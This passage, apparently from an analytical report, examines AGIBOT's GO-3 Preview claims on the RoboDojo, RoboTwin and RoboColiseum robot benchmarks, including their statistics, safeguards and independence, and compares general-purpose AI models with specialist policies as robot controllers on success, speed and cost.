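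Similarly, "without additional data" presumably means that RobotEra used no extra demonstrations for RoboDojo. VPP2 had clearly learned from much more than 20.66 hours of demonstrations. According to *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), the developers started from an existing video model and trained it further to predict what happens when a robot follows an instruction. They then trained the policy, taking care to preserve those predictions.

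VPP2 is still a useful comparison for GO-3 because both are world-action models. If DM0.5 was still on the leaderboard in October, VPP2 must have scored more than 24.90 to pass it. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes another world-action model, trained for the benchmark on the official demonstrations, that scored 16.12 with a success rate of 10.49%. How the models were trained to predict video may explain part of the difference between this model and VPP2, though they also differ in other ways.

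GO-3's result is at least twice VPP2's likely level, and the agent may account for most of the difference. But adding a learned policy to an agent doesn't guarantee a good result. On 24 October PyRUA-Lean, which had no learned policy, was well ahead of both systems that had one. GO-3 then passed PyRUA-Lean, which suggests that AGIBOT's combination works unusually well. AGIBOT could show what its world-action model contributed by testing the model and the agent separately. It should also disclose how much the system practised on RoboDojo's tasks and whether it used demonstrations beyond the official set.

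Results from research papers may not be directly comparable with those on the leaderboard. The official evaluation gives a model three colour images and the positions of the robot's arms. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) also supplies camera calibration, which makes it easier to locate objects. It does not give its agents object positions from the simulator, which no real robot would have. Researchers also choose their own test episodes, so a lead of a few points over a leaderboard entry may disappear in an official run.

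### The safeguards

Companies have a strong reason to tune their models to a famous leaderboard, and RoboDojo's July rules are meant to limit this. AI MMLab Club, a non-profit foundation, maintains the board, and academic partners run the official tests. No company may fund or help operate these tests. The official system calculates the results, so entrants can't submit their own.

Every simulated result should cover three seeds and include the spread between them. An entrant can submit three separately trained versions of a model, or one version that the organizers test three times. Even with 2,100 attempts per run, two systems that each succeed about 60% of the time can differ by about 3 points through chance alone if each is run once. With three runs each, that difference falls to less than 2 points. The rule doesn't seem to apply to everyone, since PyRUA-REAL's official evaluation used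 one seed.

The main test uses public layouts, so anyone can repeat it, but developers can also tune their models to those layouts. The organizers therefore also test each model on hidden layouts and reject it if its success rates on the public and hidden layouts differ significantly. This should catch a system that has memorised where the objects stand, but it won't catch one that has practised the tasks, because such practice carries over to new layouts. Apple's system, for example, practised on some layouts and reached 84.1% on others. Hidden tasks would be a stronger test of general ability, but RoboDojo's published rules don't include any.

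An entrant can also keep its model on its own server. The official system sends images to the server and carries out the movements that come back. This lets a company test an unreleased model, but the organizers can't see which software produced the movements. So a result can get verified status only if the company publishes the exact model it tested, along with its code, settings and instructions for repeating the result. Other results go into a separate closed-source track, which the organizers mark as "non-official and unverified".

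Under these rules, GO-3's October result can't have verified status, because AGIBOT hasn't released the model yet. The result may well be accurate, as the official system probably produced it, but outsiders can't repeat it. DM0.5 shows that a leading company can be more open, since the model's weights, training framework and workflow are all available for download.

Chen and colleagues warned that the rules might change and directed readers to the leaderboard's website for the latest version. The organizers have changed at least the layout since July, when the ranking contained only policies and human operators. A buyer should check how the board labels GO-3's row today, because agents were unranked earlier in October and a position near the top of their list may not be an official rank.

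Releasing GO-3 by the end of the year may not be enough for outsiders to verify the result. If the agent that directs it runs on another company's closed model, AGIBOT can't publish that model's weights. Outsiders could then download the world-action model but couldn't rebuild the system that took part in RoboDojo. Paid access to the closed model would help only if its owner hadn't updated it since.

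### What success in the simulator tells a buyer

Even a success rate of 69% means that nearly a third of attempts fail, which no production line would accept. Post-training could raise it for a particular task, so RoboDojo is more useful for choosing a starting point than for predicting performance at work. The scores for each dimension help with that choice because an average can hide large differences. PyRUA-Lean, for example, has a success rate of 68.33% for memory but only 38.25% for precision. A shop that often changes its stock should look at the open tasks and the randomized scenes, and a factory that wants cables plugged in should look at precision.

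The benchmark leaves out much of what AGIBOT's customers would use. Its arms stay at one table, whereas the G2 has different arms and drives around a shop. Nobody walks into the robot's path during the tests. Computing time doesn't affect the score, although a customer waiting for coffee would notice the delay.

RoboDojo's real-robot test gives some idea of how well simulated results carry over. It has 18 tasks, six for each of three robots, and each policy makes ten attempts per task. Three people judge every recording independently without knowing which policy it shows. In July the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of attempts, while human operators succeeded every time.

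Ten policies took both tests. Ranking them by score gives two lists, and if $d$ is the difference between a policy's places in the two, the rank correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 70}{10 \times 99} \approx 0.58$$

A value of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. π0.5 was first in both, but InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on real robots, and StarVLA-α fell from fourth to eighth. Ten policies are too few for a precise estimate, and Chen and colleagues point out that the tasks in the two tests don't match. Still, a buyer who used the simulation ranking to choose between two policies would sometimes have chosen the one that did worse on real robots.

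Other simulators may better predict how policies rank on real robots. NVIDIA reports a strong correlation between rankings in its RoboLab benchmark and those in RoboArena, a test on real robots. As with AGIBOT's simulator, such a correlation helps in choosing between policies but doesn't show how often the chosen one will fail.

Tests on real robots also reveal dangerous behaviour that a simulator records only as a lost point. DM0, for example, moved the robot so erratically that the testers had to watch it closely and sometimes intervene. A high simulated success rate doesn't rule out such behaviour, because a robot may complete a task and still hit the table on the way.

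GO-3 seems to have no published result on RoboDojo's real robots. To get one, AGIBOT would first have to adapt the model to the three robots, for which the organizers provide 100 demonstrations per task. The test itself is quick, since π0.5 took only 202 minutes for all 180 attempts, including scene resets. Adapting and testing GO-3 would be a modest amount of work for a company of AGIBOT's size, and the result would be more useful to a buyer than another first place in simulation.

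## How to read the RoboTwin and RoboColiseum results

AGIBOT also claims first place on RoboTwin and RoboColiseum, but both claims call for caution. The best models on RoboTwin now succeed so often that chance alone can determine which comes first. RoboColiseum leaves more room for improvement, but AGIBOT very probably helped build it.

### RoboTwin is close to its ceiling

RoboTwin 2.0 is an academic benchmark for robots with two arms. It has 50 simulated tasks, such as passing a block from one gripper to the other or lifting a pot with both. The robot attempts them in clean scenes and in randomized ones, where the lighting, background and table height change and other objects lie in the way. Chen and colleagues report at most 10 of these objects, compared with up to 25 in RoboDojo. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot finishes the task, and the result is the success rate.

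The standard recipe allows 50 demonstrations per task, all from clean scenes. A randomized scene then tests how well the model handles surroundings it wasn't trained on. Many developers now add hundreds of randomized demonstrations per task, which RoboTwin's software can generate, so their models have already been trained on clutter and odd lighting. This is a sensible way to train a robot, but it makes the randomized test much easier. Anyone comparing GO-3 Preview with a rival on RoboTwin should first check that both used the same recipe.

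In January 2026, the developers of LingBot-VA, a world-action model, reported RoboTwin success rates of about 93% in clean scenes and 92% in randomized ones. This left little room for higher scores nine months before AGIBOT launched GO-3 Preview. If AGIBOT's ranking includes results like these, GO-3 must have succeeded in more than nine out of ten attempts.

Only 7 or 8 points remain above LingBot-VA's score, and each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 points. A model that improves from 50% to 100% on one task gains a full point and may pass several rivals, even if it is no better at the other 49. The randomized scenes also do little to separate the best models, since LingBot-VA lost only about a point there. On RoboDojo, whose training data includes far fewer randomized examples, the July leader lost nearly all of its score in such scenes.

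### How many attempts it takes to separate two models

Suppose two models have long-run success rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence, a tester has to give each model about

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts. For rates above 90%, the numbers grow quickly as the gap shrinks:

| Long-run success rates | Attempts needed per model |
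|---|---|
| 92% and 97% | 320 |
| 92% and 94% | 2,550 |
| 92% and 93% | 10,900 |
| 92% and 92.5% | 44,900 |

RoboTwin's standard protocol has 5,000 attempts, or 100 per task. With that many, two equally good models with success rates around 92% can easily score a percentage point apart by chance. A lead of several points for GO-3 would be solid evidence that it is the better model, but a lead of half a point wouldn't.

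A tester can detect a difference between two models much more reliably with the same 5,000 attempts by giving both models identical scenes and comparing their results scene by scene. Say model A fails 400 times and model B 350 times. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large in the totals about one time in 17. Now suppose both models failed the same 250 scenes. Those scenes don't help to separate the models, which leaves 150 that only A failed and 100 that only B failed. With equally good models, a split that uneven would occur only about once in 600 tests.

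This kind of comparison can now be run quickly. 杨 (2026), in *上海交大发布一站式评测工具RoboScopeKit*, reports that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used four graphics cards to cut the time for RoboTwin's 5,000 attempts in clean scenes from 17.5 hours to 66 minutes. All 5,000 attempts had the same outcome as in the official evaluation and ended at the same step. At that speed, 10,900 attempts would take under two and a half hours, so researchers could readily check a half-point difference once AGIBOT releases GO-3.

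Even with more attempts, a success rate describes only one trained copy of a model. If AGIBOT trained GO-3 again with a different random seed, its success rate might change by more than its lead over other models. Developers can also run RoboTwin on their own computers, so they may test several copies and report the best one.

### What RoboColiseum measures

RoboColiseum opened on 14 August 2026. According to 机器之心's *具身智能仿真「竞技场」RoboColiseum来了* (2026), it has 78 simulated tasks and four separate leaderboards. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, describe what each one covers:

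| Board | What the robot has to do |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | Pick out the right object by colour, size, number, type or a logical condition |
| Spatial reasoning | Pick, place, sort or stack objects by position, size or number |
| General manipulation | Open doors, pour, scoop, sort packages, organize shelves |
| Robustness | Follow the same instructions when something about the scene, camera or wording has changed |

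The number 78 makes the benchmark look broader than it is. Huang and colleagues list 10 instruction tasks, 8 spatial tasks and 10 manipulation tasks. The robustness board reuses the 10 instruction tasks under five kinds of disturbance. If each combination counts as a task, that would add 50 and bring the total to exactly 78, with only 28 different tasks among them. The overall result is the plain average of the four boards, so half of it comes from the same 10 instruction tasks, with and without disturbances.

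One advantage of the reuse is that subtracting a model's robustness score from its instruction score shows how much the disturbances lowered its score. In October, a system called Paimon lost only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GigaBrain-0.7 lost 0.14. The same subtraction for GO-3 would be useful to a shop whose cameras get knocked or dirty.

RoboColiseum's results are scores, not success rates. It divides each task into steps and averages the step scores. For example, when the task is to throw away trash, the simulator checks whether the robot has reached the trash, picked it up, carried it to the bin and dropped it inside. If the four checks count equally, a robot that drops the trash next to the bin scores 0.75. This is one reason results look so much better on RoboColiseum than on RoboDojo. DM0.5 scored 24.90 out of 100 on RoboDojo in August and the equivalent of 70.76 on RoboColiseum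 in October.

The organizers keep the training and test sets separate, and some test scenes are of a different kind from those in the training data. Entrants can also submit models trained on recordings from real robots. As on RoboDojo, they can keep the model on their own computers. But the platform publishes the training code and weights for several well-known baseline models, so outsiders can reproduce those results.

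RoboColiseum also claims a correlation of 89.5% between its results and those on real robots, and a difference of less than 10% for the same model. The second figure is more useful to a buyer, because the correlation only helps to rank models. Its reliability depends on which tasks and how many models it covers. For example, a factory that needs robots to plug in cables wouldn't learn much from a close match on picking up blocks.

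### Which first place GO-3 could have won

The headline claim that GO-3 Preview took first place on RoboColiseum could refer to the overall ranking or to any of the four boards. On 20 October, nine days before AGIBOT's launch, Huang and colleagues published a comparison of leading policies from the official overall ranking and four general-purpose models they tested themselves. The comparison shows roughly what GO-3 had to beat.

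| Ranking | Best policy listed | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | Paimon, 0.7754 | Claude Opus 5.5, 0.7628 |
| Instruction following | Paimon, 0.8961 | GPT-6 Astra, 0.9935 |
| Spatial reasoning | HiDream-O1-Embodied, 0.7437 | Claude Opus 5.5, 0.8250 |
| General manipulation | Paimon, 0.6613 | Claude Opus 5.5, 0.4670 |
| Robustness | Paimon, 0.8653 | GPT-6 Astra, 0.8042 |

If GO-3 led the overall ranking on 29 October, it presumably scored more than 0.7754. The score needed to lead a single board is less certain, because a policy with a weak overall result could have led that board without appearing in the comparison. On instruction following and spatial reasoning, even the best policy could score below a general-purpose model.

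The overall ranking is a poor guide to how well a system handles objects. Paimon was 0.125 ahead of GigaBrain-0.7 overall, but only 0.029 ahead on general manipulation. The manipulation board accounts for about 6% of the overall gap, and the rest comes from picking the right object, understanding positions and coping with disturbances. For a buyer, GO-3's manipulation score is probably the most informative of the four, because no listed system had reached 0.67 on that board and its tasks resemble paid work.

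First places on RoboColiseum can also be short-lived. *HiDream.ai Launches HiDream-O1-Embodied* (2026), a press release from a Beijing AI company, announced on 8 September that the company's model led the robustness board with 0.692. By 20 October the model had improved to 0.798, but Paimon was well ahead of it. The September score would have come seventh among the eight systems in the October comparison.

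HiDream.ai trained its model on incomplete and noisy images, which are among the disturbances that the board tests. This is good engineering, since real cameras fail. But the result shows how well the model handles disturbances it was trained on, and a real site will produce others. If GO-3 led this board, the meaning of its result also depends on whether it was trained on the disturbances tested.

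Paimon led the overall ranking by only 0.0062 over HiDream-O1-Embodied. Huang and colleagues ran the general-purpose models once per test case with a single random seed. If the policies' results also come from single runs, a gap that small could be due to chance. A buyer should check GO-3's margin as well as its rank, and the date of the ranking, since the board changes continuously.

### AGIBOT's part in RoboColiseum

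The launch announcement calls RoboColiseum a public and neutral arena but doesn't name the organization that runs or pays for it. The October report lists no affiliations, funder or simulator. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) confirms that the platform issued this report, so the report's authors are a good clue to who runs or funds the platform.

One of the two corresponding authors, Maoqing Yao, is almost certainly the Yao Maoqing who presented GO-3 Preview for AGIBOT nine days later. Yao is also a corresponding author of Yin and colleagues' paper on Genie Sim 3.0, AGIBOT's simulation platform. Three more of the report's authors, Da Huang, Jichao Wang and Junhui Wu, co-wrote that paper.

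The tests also match. AGIBOT says its Genie Sim Benchmark has suites for instruction following, spatial understanding, manipulation skills and robustness, which are the same as RoboColiseum's four boards. The only Genie Sim suite without a matching board is the one for transfer to real robots. One of RoboColiseum's baseline models, ACoT-VLA, is AGIBOT's own, and AGIBOT also used it as the baseline for its 2026 robotics competition.

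The timing also fits the possibility that RoboColiseum is AGIBOT's simulation platform under a new name. eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* reports that AGIBOT planned to launch an online simulation leaderboard. On 1 July, ITBear's *智元AGIBOT WORLD CHALLENGE仿真评测平台内测 携手多方共筑科研新平台* (2026) reported that the company was testing such a platform, built on the Genie Sim Benchmark, with Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Tsinghua University as partners. RoboColiseum opened six weeks later, after its own internal test. However, ITBear expected AGIBOT's platform to open to researchers only after about three months.

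This evidence is unofficial, but the shared authors alone make it very likely that AGIBOT was involved in RoboColiseum. The platform most likely runs on Genie Sim. Who funds it is less clear, since AGIBOT's platform had partners. AGIBOT and RoboColiseum should add a sentence to the website explaining their connection and who funds the platform, because a reader of the launch news would naturally assume that an independent group had ranked GO-3 first.

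AGIBOT's involvement doesn't make the result false. In the October report, Yao and the other authors ranked Paimon and HiDream-O1-Embodied at the top, and none of the eight entries has a recognizable AGIBOT name. Genie Sim is also open source, so rivals can train their models in the same kind of simulation.

AGIBOT could still have had an advantage without anyone cheating. The people who design a test know which objects the robot will meet, how the simulator handles contact and what earns partial credit. If they work alongside the people who train GO-3, some of that knowledge is likely to influence the training data, even if nobody looks at the test set. AGIBOT may also be familiar with the test robot. Huang and colleagues switched off control of its waist, head and base in one experiment, so it apparently has all three, as AGIBOT's G2 does. An outside group could remove most of these doubts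 by writing new tasks for the simulator and running GO-3 and its rivals on them.

### What three first places add up to

Three wins are impressive if the tests are independent. If five models are equally good, each has a 1 in 5 chance of winning any one test by luck, and a 1 in 125 chance of winning three unrelated tests. But if the tests are so alike that the winner of one always wins the others, the chance of winning all three is still 1 in 5. RoboDojo, RoboTwin and RoboColiseum fall somewhere in between.

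Tianxing Chen, Yao Mu and Ping Luo are leading researchers on both RoboDojo and RoboTwin, and RoboDojo's designers aimed for more clutter than RoboTwin has. RoboColiseum seems to have a separate team, but it probably includes people from the company whose model won.

RoboDojo runs on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Genie Sim 3.0 does too, according to GamesBeat's *Agibot unveils Genie Sim 3.0 open-source robot simulation platform*, which means RoboColiseum probably does as well. RoboTwin 2.0 uses another simulator, SAPIEN, although NVIDIA says the RoboTwin team is building extended versions with NVIDIA's software. A model that learned to exploit how Isaac Sim handles contact could therefore score higher on two of the three boards without performing better on a real robot.

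Many of the tasks are also similar. In all three tests, robots pick up, place and arrange rigid objects, mostly within reach of a table, under varied lighting and backgrounds. RoboTwin and RoboColiseum both include stacking bowls and lifting a pot. But the overlap is far from complete, because RoboDojo adds memory tasks and tasks without demonstrations, and RoboColiseum adds doors and pouring.

AGIBOT most likely won the three benchmarks with separately fine-tuned versions of its model, which is normal practice because each benchmark supplies its own training data. The type of system may also have differed. AGIBOT entered RoboDojo with GO-3 Nano Preview, an agent directing a world-action model, but developers normally enter RoboTwin with a learned policy alone, and RoboColiseum accepts both kinds of system. RoboDojo uses ARX arms, most RoboTwin results come from AgileX arms, and RoboColiseum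 probably uses an AGIBOT robot.

If the results came from three tuned versions of GO-3, they would show that it is a good starting point for further training, which is what a customer with engineers and demonstrations needs. If one set of weights won everywhere, that would be much stronger evidence of general skill, and would matter more to someone who wants to use the model without further training. AGIBOT can clarify this by naming the exact weights behind each result and stating whether an agent was involved.

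Until then, the RoboDojo result deserves the most weight, even though GO-3 ranked second there a day after the launch. Academic partners run that test, and the leading systems' scores were still far enough apart for their ranking to be meaningful. The RoboTwin result mainly shows that GO-3 is among the strong models at the top of a nearly solved test. Someone outside AGIBOT needs to confirm the RoboColiseum result.

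## How general-purpose AI models compare as robot controllers

General-purpose AI models beat every robot policy on two of RoboColiseum's four boards in the October comparison. A robot builder in late 2026 can therefore choose between training a specialist such as GO-3 Preview on robot data and connecting a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 to the arm. This choice barely existed at the start of the year. Apple's researchers call the second option an agentic manipulation policy, meaning that the model commands the arm directly and revises its actions as the task unfolds.

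### AGIBOT's answer and the opposing view

Qi reports that GPT-6 Astra's skill with robots has led people in China to say that AI will soon "break through" the whole field. Some companies that built robot models have switched to selling data. Yao Maoqing responded at the launch that general-purpose models decide too slowly and are too expensive for factory work that needs quick, precise reactions.

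Peng Zhihui described two possible futures. In the first, general-purpose models keep improving and become open to everyone, and companies compete on connecting them to the physical world cheaply and reliably. In the second, models still need data from particular robots and workplaces, and the company with the most robots at work has the best data. Peng thinks robot makers win either way. AGIBOT may, but in the first future its success would come from making robots, and GO-3 would have lost much of its purpose.

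Bagherieh and colleagues at Apple argue the opposite. They concede that their agent is slow, but say that a specialist that fails every other task isn't practical either, and that speeding up a capable system is more promising. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods backed by more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. The paper suggests that robotics may be the next field where this happens.

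### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

Several of RoboDojo's researchers submitted GPT-6 Astra's entry. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the model three camera images, the positions of the arms and a written description of each task and its scoring stages. At each turn, Astra output a target position for one or both grippers, and ordinary motion-planning software moved the arms there. With a success rate of 22.48% and a score of 28.97, Astra ranked above all 40 learned policies on the leaderboard on 10 September. The ability was new, since GPT-5.5 succeeded only 0.88% of the time with the same software.

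The average hides a very uneven profile. DM0.5 was the best learned policy at the time:

| Dimension | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Long-horizon | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open | 31.00% | 2.08% |

Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no learned policy reached 5%. Astra failed every attempt to insert the tubes, which DM0.5 did 59% of the time. The learned policies didn't receive the written task descriptions, which may account for part of Astra's lead.

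The claim in 网易 that GO-3 Preview beat Astra is almost certainly true of AGIBOT's entry, since GO-3's success rate was most likely between 48% and 69%. But the result doesn't show whether specialist models control robots better than general-purpose ones, because the agent in that entry may run on a general-purpose model.

In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, SenseNova's Joint Research Team (2026) let Astra study the training demonstrations and write itself notes and code before the test, and gave it ten times the usual number of movement steps. Astra did far better under these conditions, succeeding in 81.9% of RoboDojo attempts, but each attempt took more than three hours on average.

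### Apple's trials on real robots

Apple's AMP1 software connects a general-purpose model to a robot through a programming interface. The model writes short Python programs that fetch camera images, measure objects and move the gripper through a series of timed positions. AMP1 blocks movements that are too fast or out of reach. It has no built-in functions for grasping, placing or pushing, so the model has to work out these actions itself, look at the result and write the next program.

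For the real-world test, Bagherieh and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and three copies of the same single-armed robot. They compared it with π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and FLUX 3 Action, a world-action model from Black Forest Labs. Each system made nine attempts at each of 12 tasks, including these:

| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 |
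| Pack canned food into a bin | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Put away all the tools except the hammer | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Put an upside-down bowl on a plate | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Push four cubes into a row with a spatula | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All 12 tasks, out of 108 attempts | 30 | 49 | 104 |

The specialists often picked up the wrong object, sometimes the hammer they were supposed to leave. The bowl lay on top of a bin and was too wide to grip there. In one attempt, AMP1 dragged the plate up against the bin and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. A policy that has only learned to grasp and place objects couldn't do this.

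The rules gave AMP1 one advantage. When a collision stopped the arm, AMP1 could reset it and continue, whereas a specialist's attempt ended. Without resets, AMP1 succeeded 94 times, still nearly twice FLUX's total, but its successes on the canned food fell from nine to three, below FLUX's seven. The specialists also seem to have had no further training on the 12 tasks. AGIBOT would normally post-train GO-3 before a customer relied on it, so the trials show much more about how each kind of model handles a new job than about how it handles one it has prepared for.

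AMP1 succeeded in 82.8% of attempts at RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks when it used Opus 5.5, and in 85.6% when it used Gemini 4 Argon. The best learned policy on RoboLab's leaderboard reached 51.0%. Vague instructions hardly affected AMP1, but they cut FLUX's success rate from 42.9% to 28.4%, which matters for a robot that takes orders from customers.

As on RoboDojo, the software around the model greatly affects its success rate. On 30 of the RoboLab tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded 84.7% of the time with AMP1 and 25.3% with Astranomy, an NVIDIA system that takes one small movement at a time from the model and doesn't let it run code.

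Two other real-robot tests went less well. Leet and colleagues gave nine general-purpose models six RoboDojo tasks on a two-armed robot, with at most 40 actions per attempt. The best, Gemini 4 Argon, averaged 48.4% with credit for partial progress, and complete successes were rare. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware trials because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Astra did better in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026). According to Leet and colleagues, it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task setups, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars.

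Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In the SenseNova team's trials, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to move rigid objects but failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. Apple's 12 tasks didn't involve plugs, cloth or a second arm.

### How Apple's agent learns from practice

On RoboDojo, AMP1 with Opus 5.5 started at 26.4%, slightly above Astra's result. Bagherieh and colleagues then built AMP1+, which adds a memory without changing the model's weights. The memory is a folder that the agent reads before each attempt. It can hold anything, but usually contains written advice and a library of useful code.

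To practise a task, four copies of the agent attempt it at the same time, each with the objects laid out differently. The benchmark reports only whether each attempt succeeded. One of the four copies then reviews the results, code and images of every attempt so far, rewrites the folder and decides whether more practice is worthwhile. If it is, four new attempts begin with the updated folder. Practice lasts at most 12 rounds, or 48 attempts. The researchers then test the final folder on layouts the agent hasn't seen.

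In one task, based on Mahjong, the robot has to take a tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. The instructions don't mention that the tile must be the right way up. After one failure and one success in the same round, the agent enlarged the last image from each and saw that the red symbol was at the top in the failed attempt and at the bottom in the successful one. It traced the difference to which end of the face-down tile the gripper had picked up, and wrote down which end was the top. A round later, it also learned to open the gripper before reaching for the stack. The success rate on new layouts rose from 10% to 100%.

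A policy trained on demonstrations can learn such a rule by copying them. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, G0.5, a specialist, succeeded at the Mahjong task 90% of the time, while Astra never did. Instead of demonstrations, the agent needed RoboDojo's automatic assessment of each attempt.

Practising every task raised AMP1+'s success rate to 84.1%. The researchers ran the practice procedure five times per task and kept the folder that did best on a separate set of layouts, so a task could take up to 240 practice attempts. Because they chose the folder before the final test, they didn't pick it for a lucky test result. But a company that ran the procedure only once should expect a lower success rate.

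A single pass through the tasks is closer to what would be practical at a new site. The agent attempted each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and kept only lessons that might help with any task. Its success rate across all tasks rose to 57.6%. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last 12, which it hadn't yet attempted, had risen from 24% to 47%. It had learned facts about the robot, such as its coordinates and physical limits, and had saved code for grasping and placing. The researchers tried only one order of tasks, so the exact gain is uncertain.

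This is good evidence for the idea behind Genie Master's stored notes, and it rests on many more counted attempts than AGIBOT has published for its shop. One model's notes can also help a cheaper model. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% after its own practice and 42.7% with the folder of notes that Opus 5.5 had written.

These results don't show that Apple's agent is better than GO-3 Preview, because Apple ran the RoboDojo tests itself, outside the official leaderboard, and didn't test GO-3. A fair comparison would require giving both systems the same demonstrations, practice and feedback, then testing them on the same layouts.

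### What the thinking time costs

In successful attempts at real-world tasks, AMP1 averaged 280 seconds, including 211 seconds of reasoning, compared with 44 seconds for FLUX and 62 for π0.5. The specialists succeeded mostly at the easier tasks, so their averages come mostly from those.

Weighting AMP1's time on each task by how often FLUX succeeded at it makes the comparison fairer and lowers AMP1's average to 210 seconds, still nearly five times FLUX's. Only about 50 of those seconds are movement, so AMP1 would be almost as fast as FLUX if its reasoning took no time.

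The difference is decisive in a factory such as Longcheer's, where AGIBOT's robots took 22.5 seconds per item, or 160 an hour. In the Shanghai shop, each robot other than the greeter completed one task every seven minutes on average, so AMP1 might be fast enough to restock at night, though a customer waiting at the counter would notice how slow it is.

Leet and colleagues measured the cost of each completed subtask, such as putting one object into a safe, and their results also support Yao's objection. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the cheapest at $0.38 but took over four minutes. The fastest configuration of Astra took 1.1 minutes and cost $4.51. Even if handling a tablet cost only $0.38, running the model on a line that handles 160 tablets an hour would cost $61 an hour, and it would still be far too slow.

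It's unclear how long the objection will hold. The fastest model in Leet and colleagues' test completed 12 subtasks an hour in July and 54 by early September. The best score on the test doubled about every 54 days between July and October, but it can't keep doing so for long, since one more doubling would take it from 48% to 97%. Bagherieh and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate the $61 would fall to about $6 by late 2027, though a lower price wouldn't by itself make the model run faster.

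Speed also affects whether a decision is still right when the arm carries it out. The SenseNova team had Astra control an AGIBOT G2 in a simulated apartment that keeps running while the model computes its next action. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but it turned the burner off about 90 seconds after the egg was done, and the egg was already charred. In a shop, the same delay could make the robot reach for a bottle that a customer has already taken.

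### Letting one model plan and another act

A builder can also combine the two, with a general-purpose model deciding what to do and a specialist handling the movements that need fast reactions. The SenseNova team's experiments on RoboDojo show how much depends on supervision:

| Arrangement | Success rate | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | – |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.6 |
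| Astra sets goals, π0.5 acts unchecked | 5.83% | 0.4 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.83% | 2.8 |
| Astra reviews movements and has notes from demonstrations | 54.17% | 19.3 |

Tokens are the units of text and image data that a model processes, and the team estimates that a million tokens cost about one dollar. Planning alone was cheap but worked no better than π0.5 by itself. Reviewing the arm's movements before execution cost about as much as using Astra alone and worked considerably better.

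In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace many failures to the moment when the planner hands control to the policy. A policy trained on whole tasks works reliably only from positions like those in its demonstrations. If the policy misses a cup and the planner moves the arm before calling it again, the arm's new position may be unlike any in the demonstrations. In the combined system the researchers used for comparison, only 37% of attempts succeeded after such a correction.

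They therefore trained π0.5 only on short stretches of contact, such as picking up a stapler, from many starting positions near the object. The planner, Opus 5.5, moves the gripper to 8 to 12 centimetres above the grasp point, hands control to π0.5 for a few seconds at most, then checks the result. This system succeeded in 98.4% of RoboTwin's randomized scenes, compared with 72.0% for the best rival combination. On 26 RoboDojo tasks it reached 69.2%, compared with 30.8% for a general-purpose agent without a specialist and 8.5% for π0.5 alone. The 26 tasks leave out the precision and long-horizon groups, so the 69.2% isn't comparable with Apple's 84.1%.

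Planning with Opus 5.5 cost about $1.53 per attempt. The team then retrained the policy on the system's successes so it could take over earlier. This cut costs by 41% and time by 37.5% without lowering the success rate.

Apple's results give mixed support for combining models. When Bagherieh and colleagues added ready-made grasping and placing routines to AMP1, the six weakest general-purpose models improved, but the four strongest did worse, by up to 7.5 percentage points. The routines retried failed grasps internally and didn't report what had gone wrong, so a strong model couldn't correct the cause. They weren't learned policies like GO-3, but any specialist that reports only success or failure could create the same problem.

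GO-3 Preview with Genie Master is one of the combined designs, so AGIBOT's approach already includes much of what supporters of general-purpose models want. The company hasn't said which model does the planning, how often that model checks a movement in progress, or whether it can take over the arm. In the SenseNova experiments, design choices like these made the difference between a 6% success rate and a 26% one.

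A general-purpose model can also do most of its reasoning in advance by writing the program that controls the robot. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that wrote and revised a controller for RoboDojo without training any model. The controller can call π0.5 for movements and can call a language model up to 20 times per attempt. It scored 62.1 on layouts that the agents hadn't used. Writing it cost $472 for all 42 tasks, excluding language model calls during attempts.

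### Which approach suits which job

A post-trained specialist is the better choice for a production line that repeats one task every 20 or 30 seconds. The task repeats often enough to justify the demonstrations and practice a specialist needs, and no general-purpose model is close to the required speed. A specialist is also better for cable insertion, where Astra failed at every plug, and for work on a moving belt, because AMP1 can't change a movement partway through. Walking robots also need specialist control for balance. Anthropic found that the general-purpose models it tested couldn't control humanoids without a pretrained policy.

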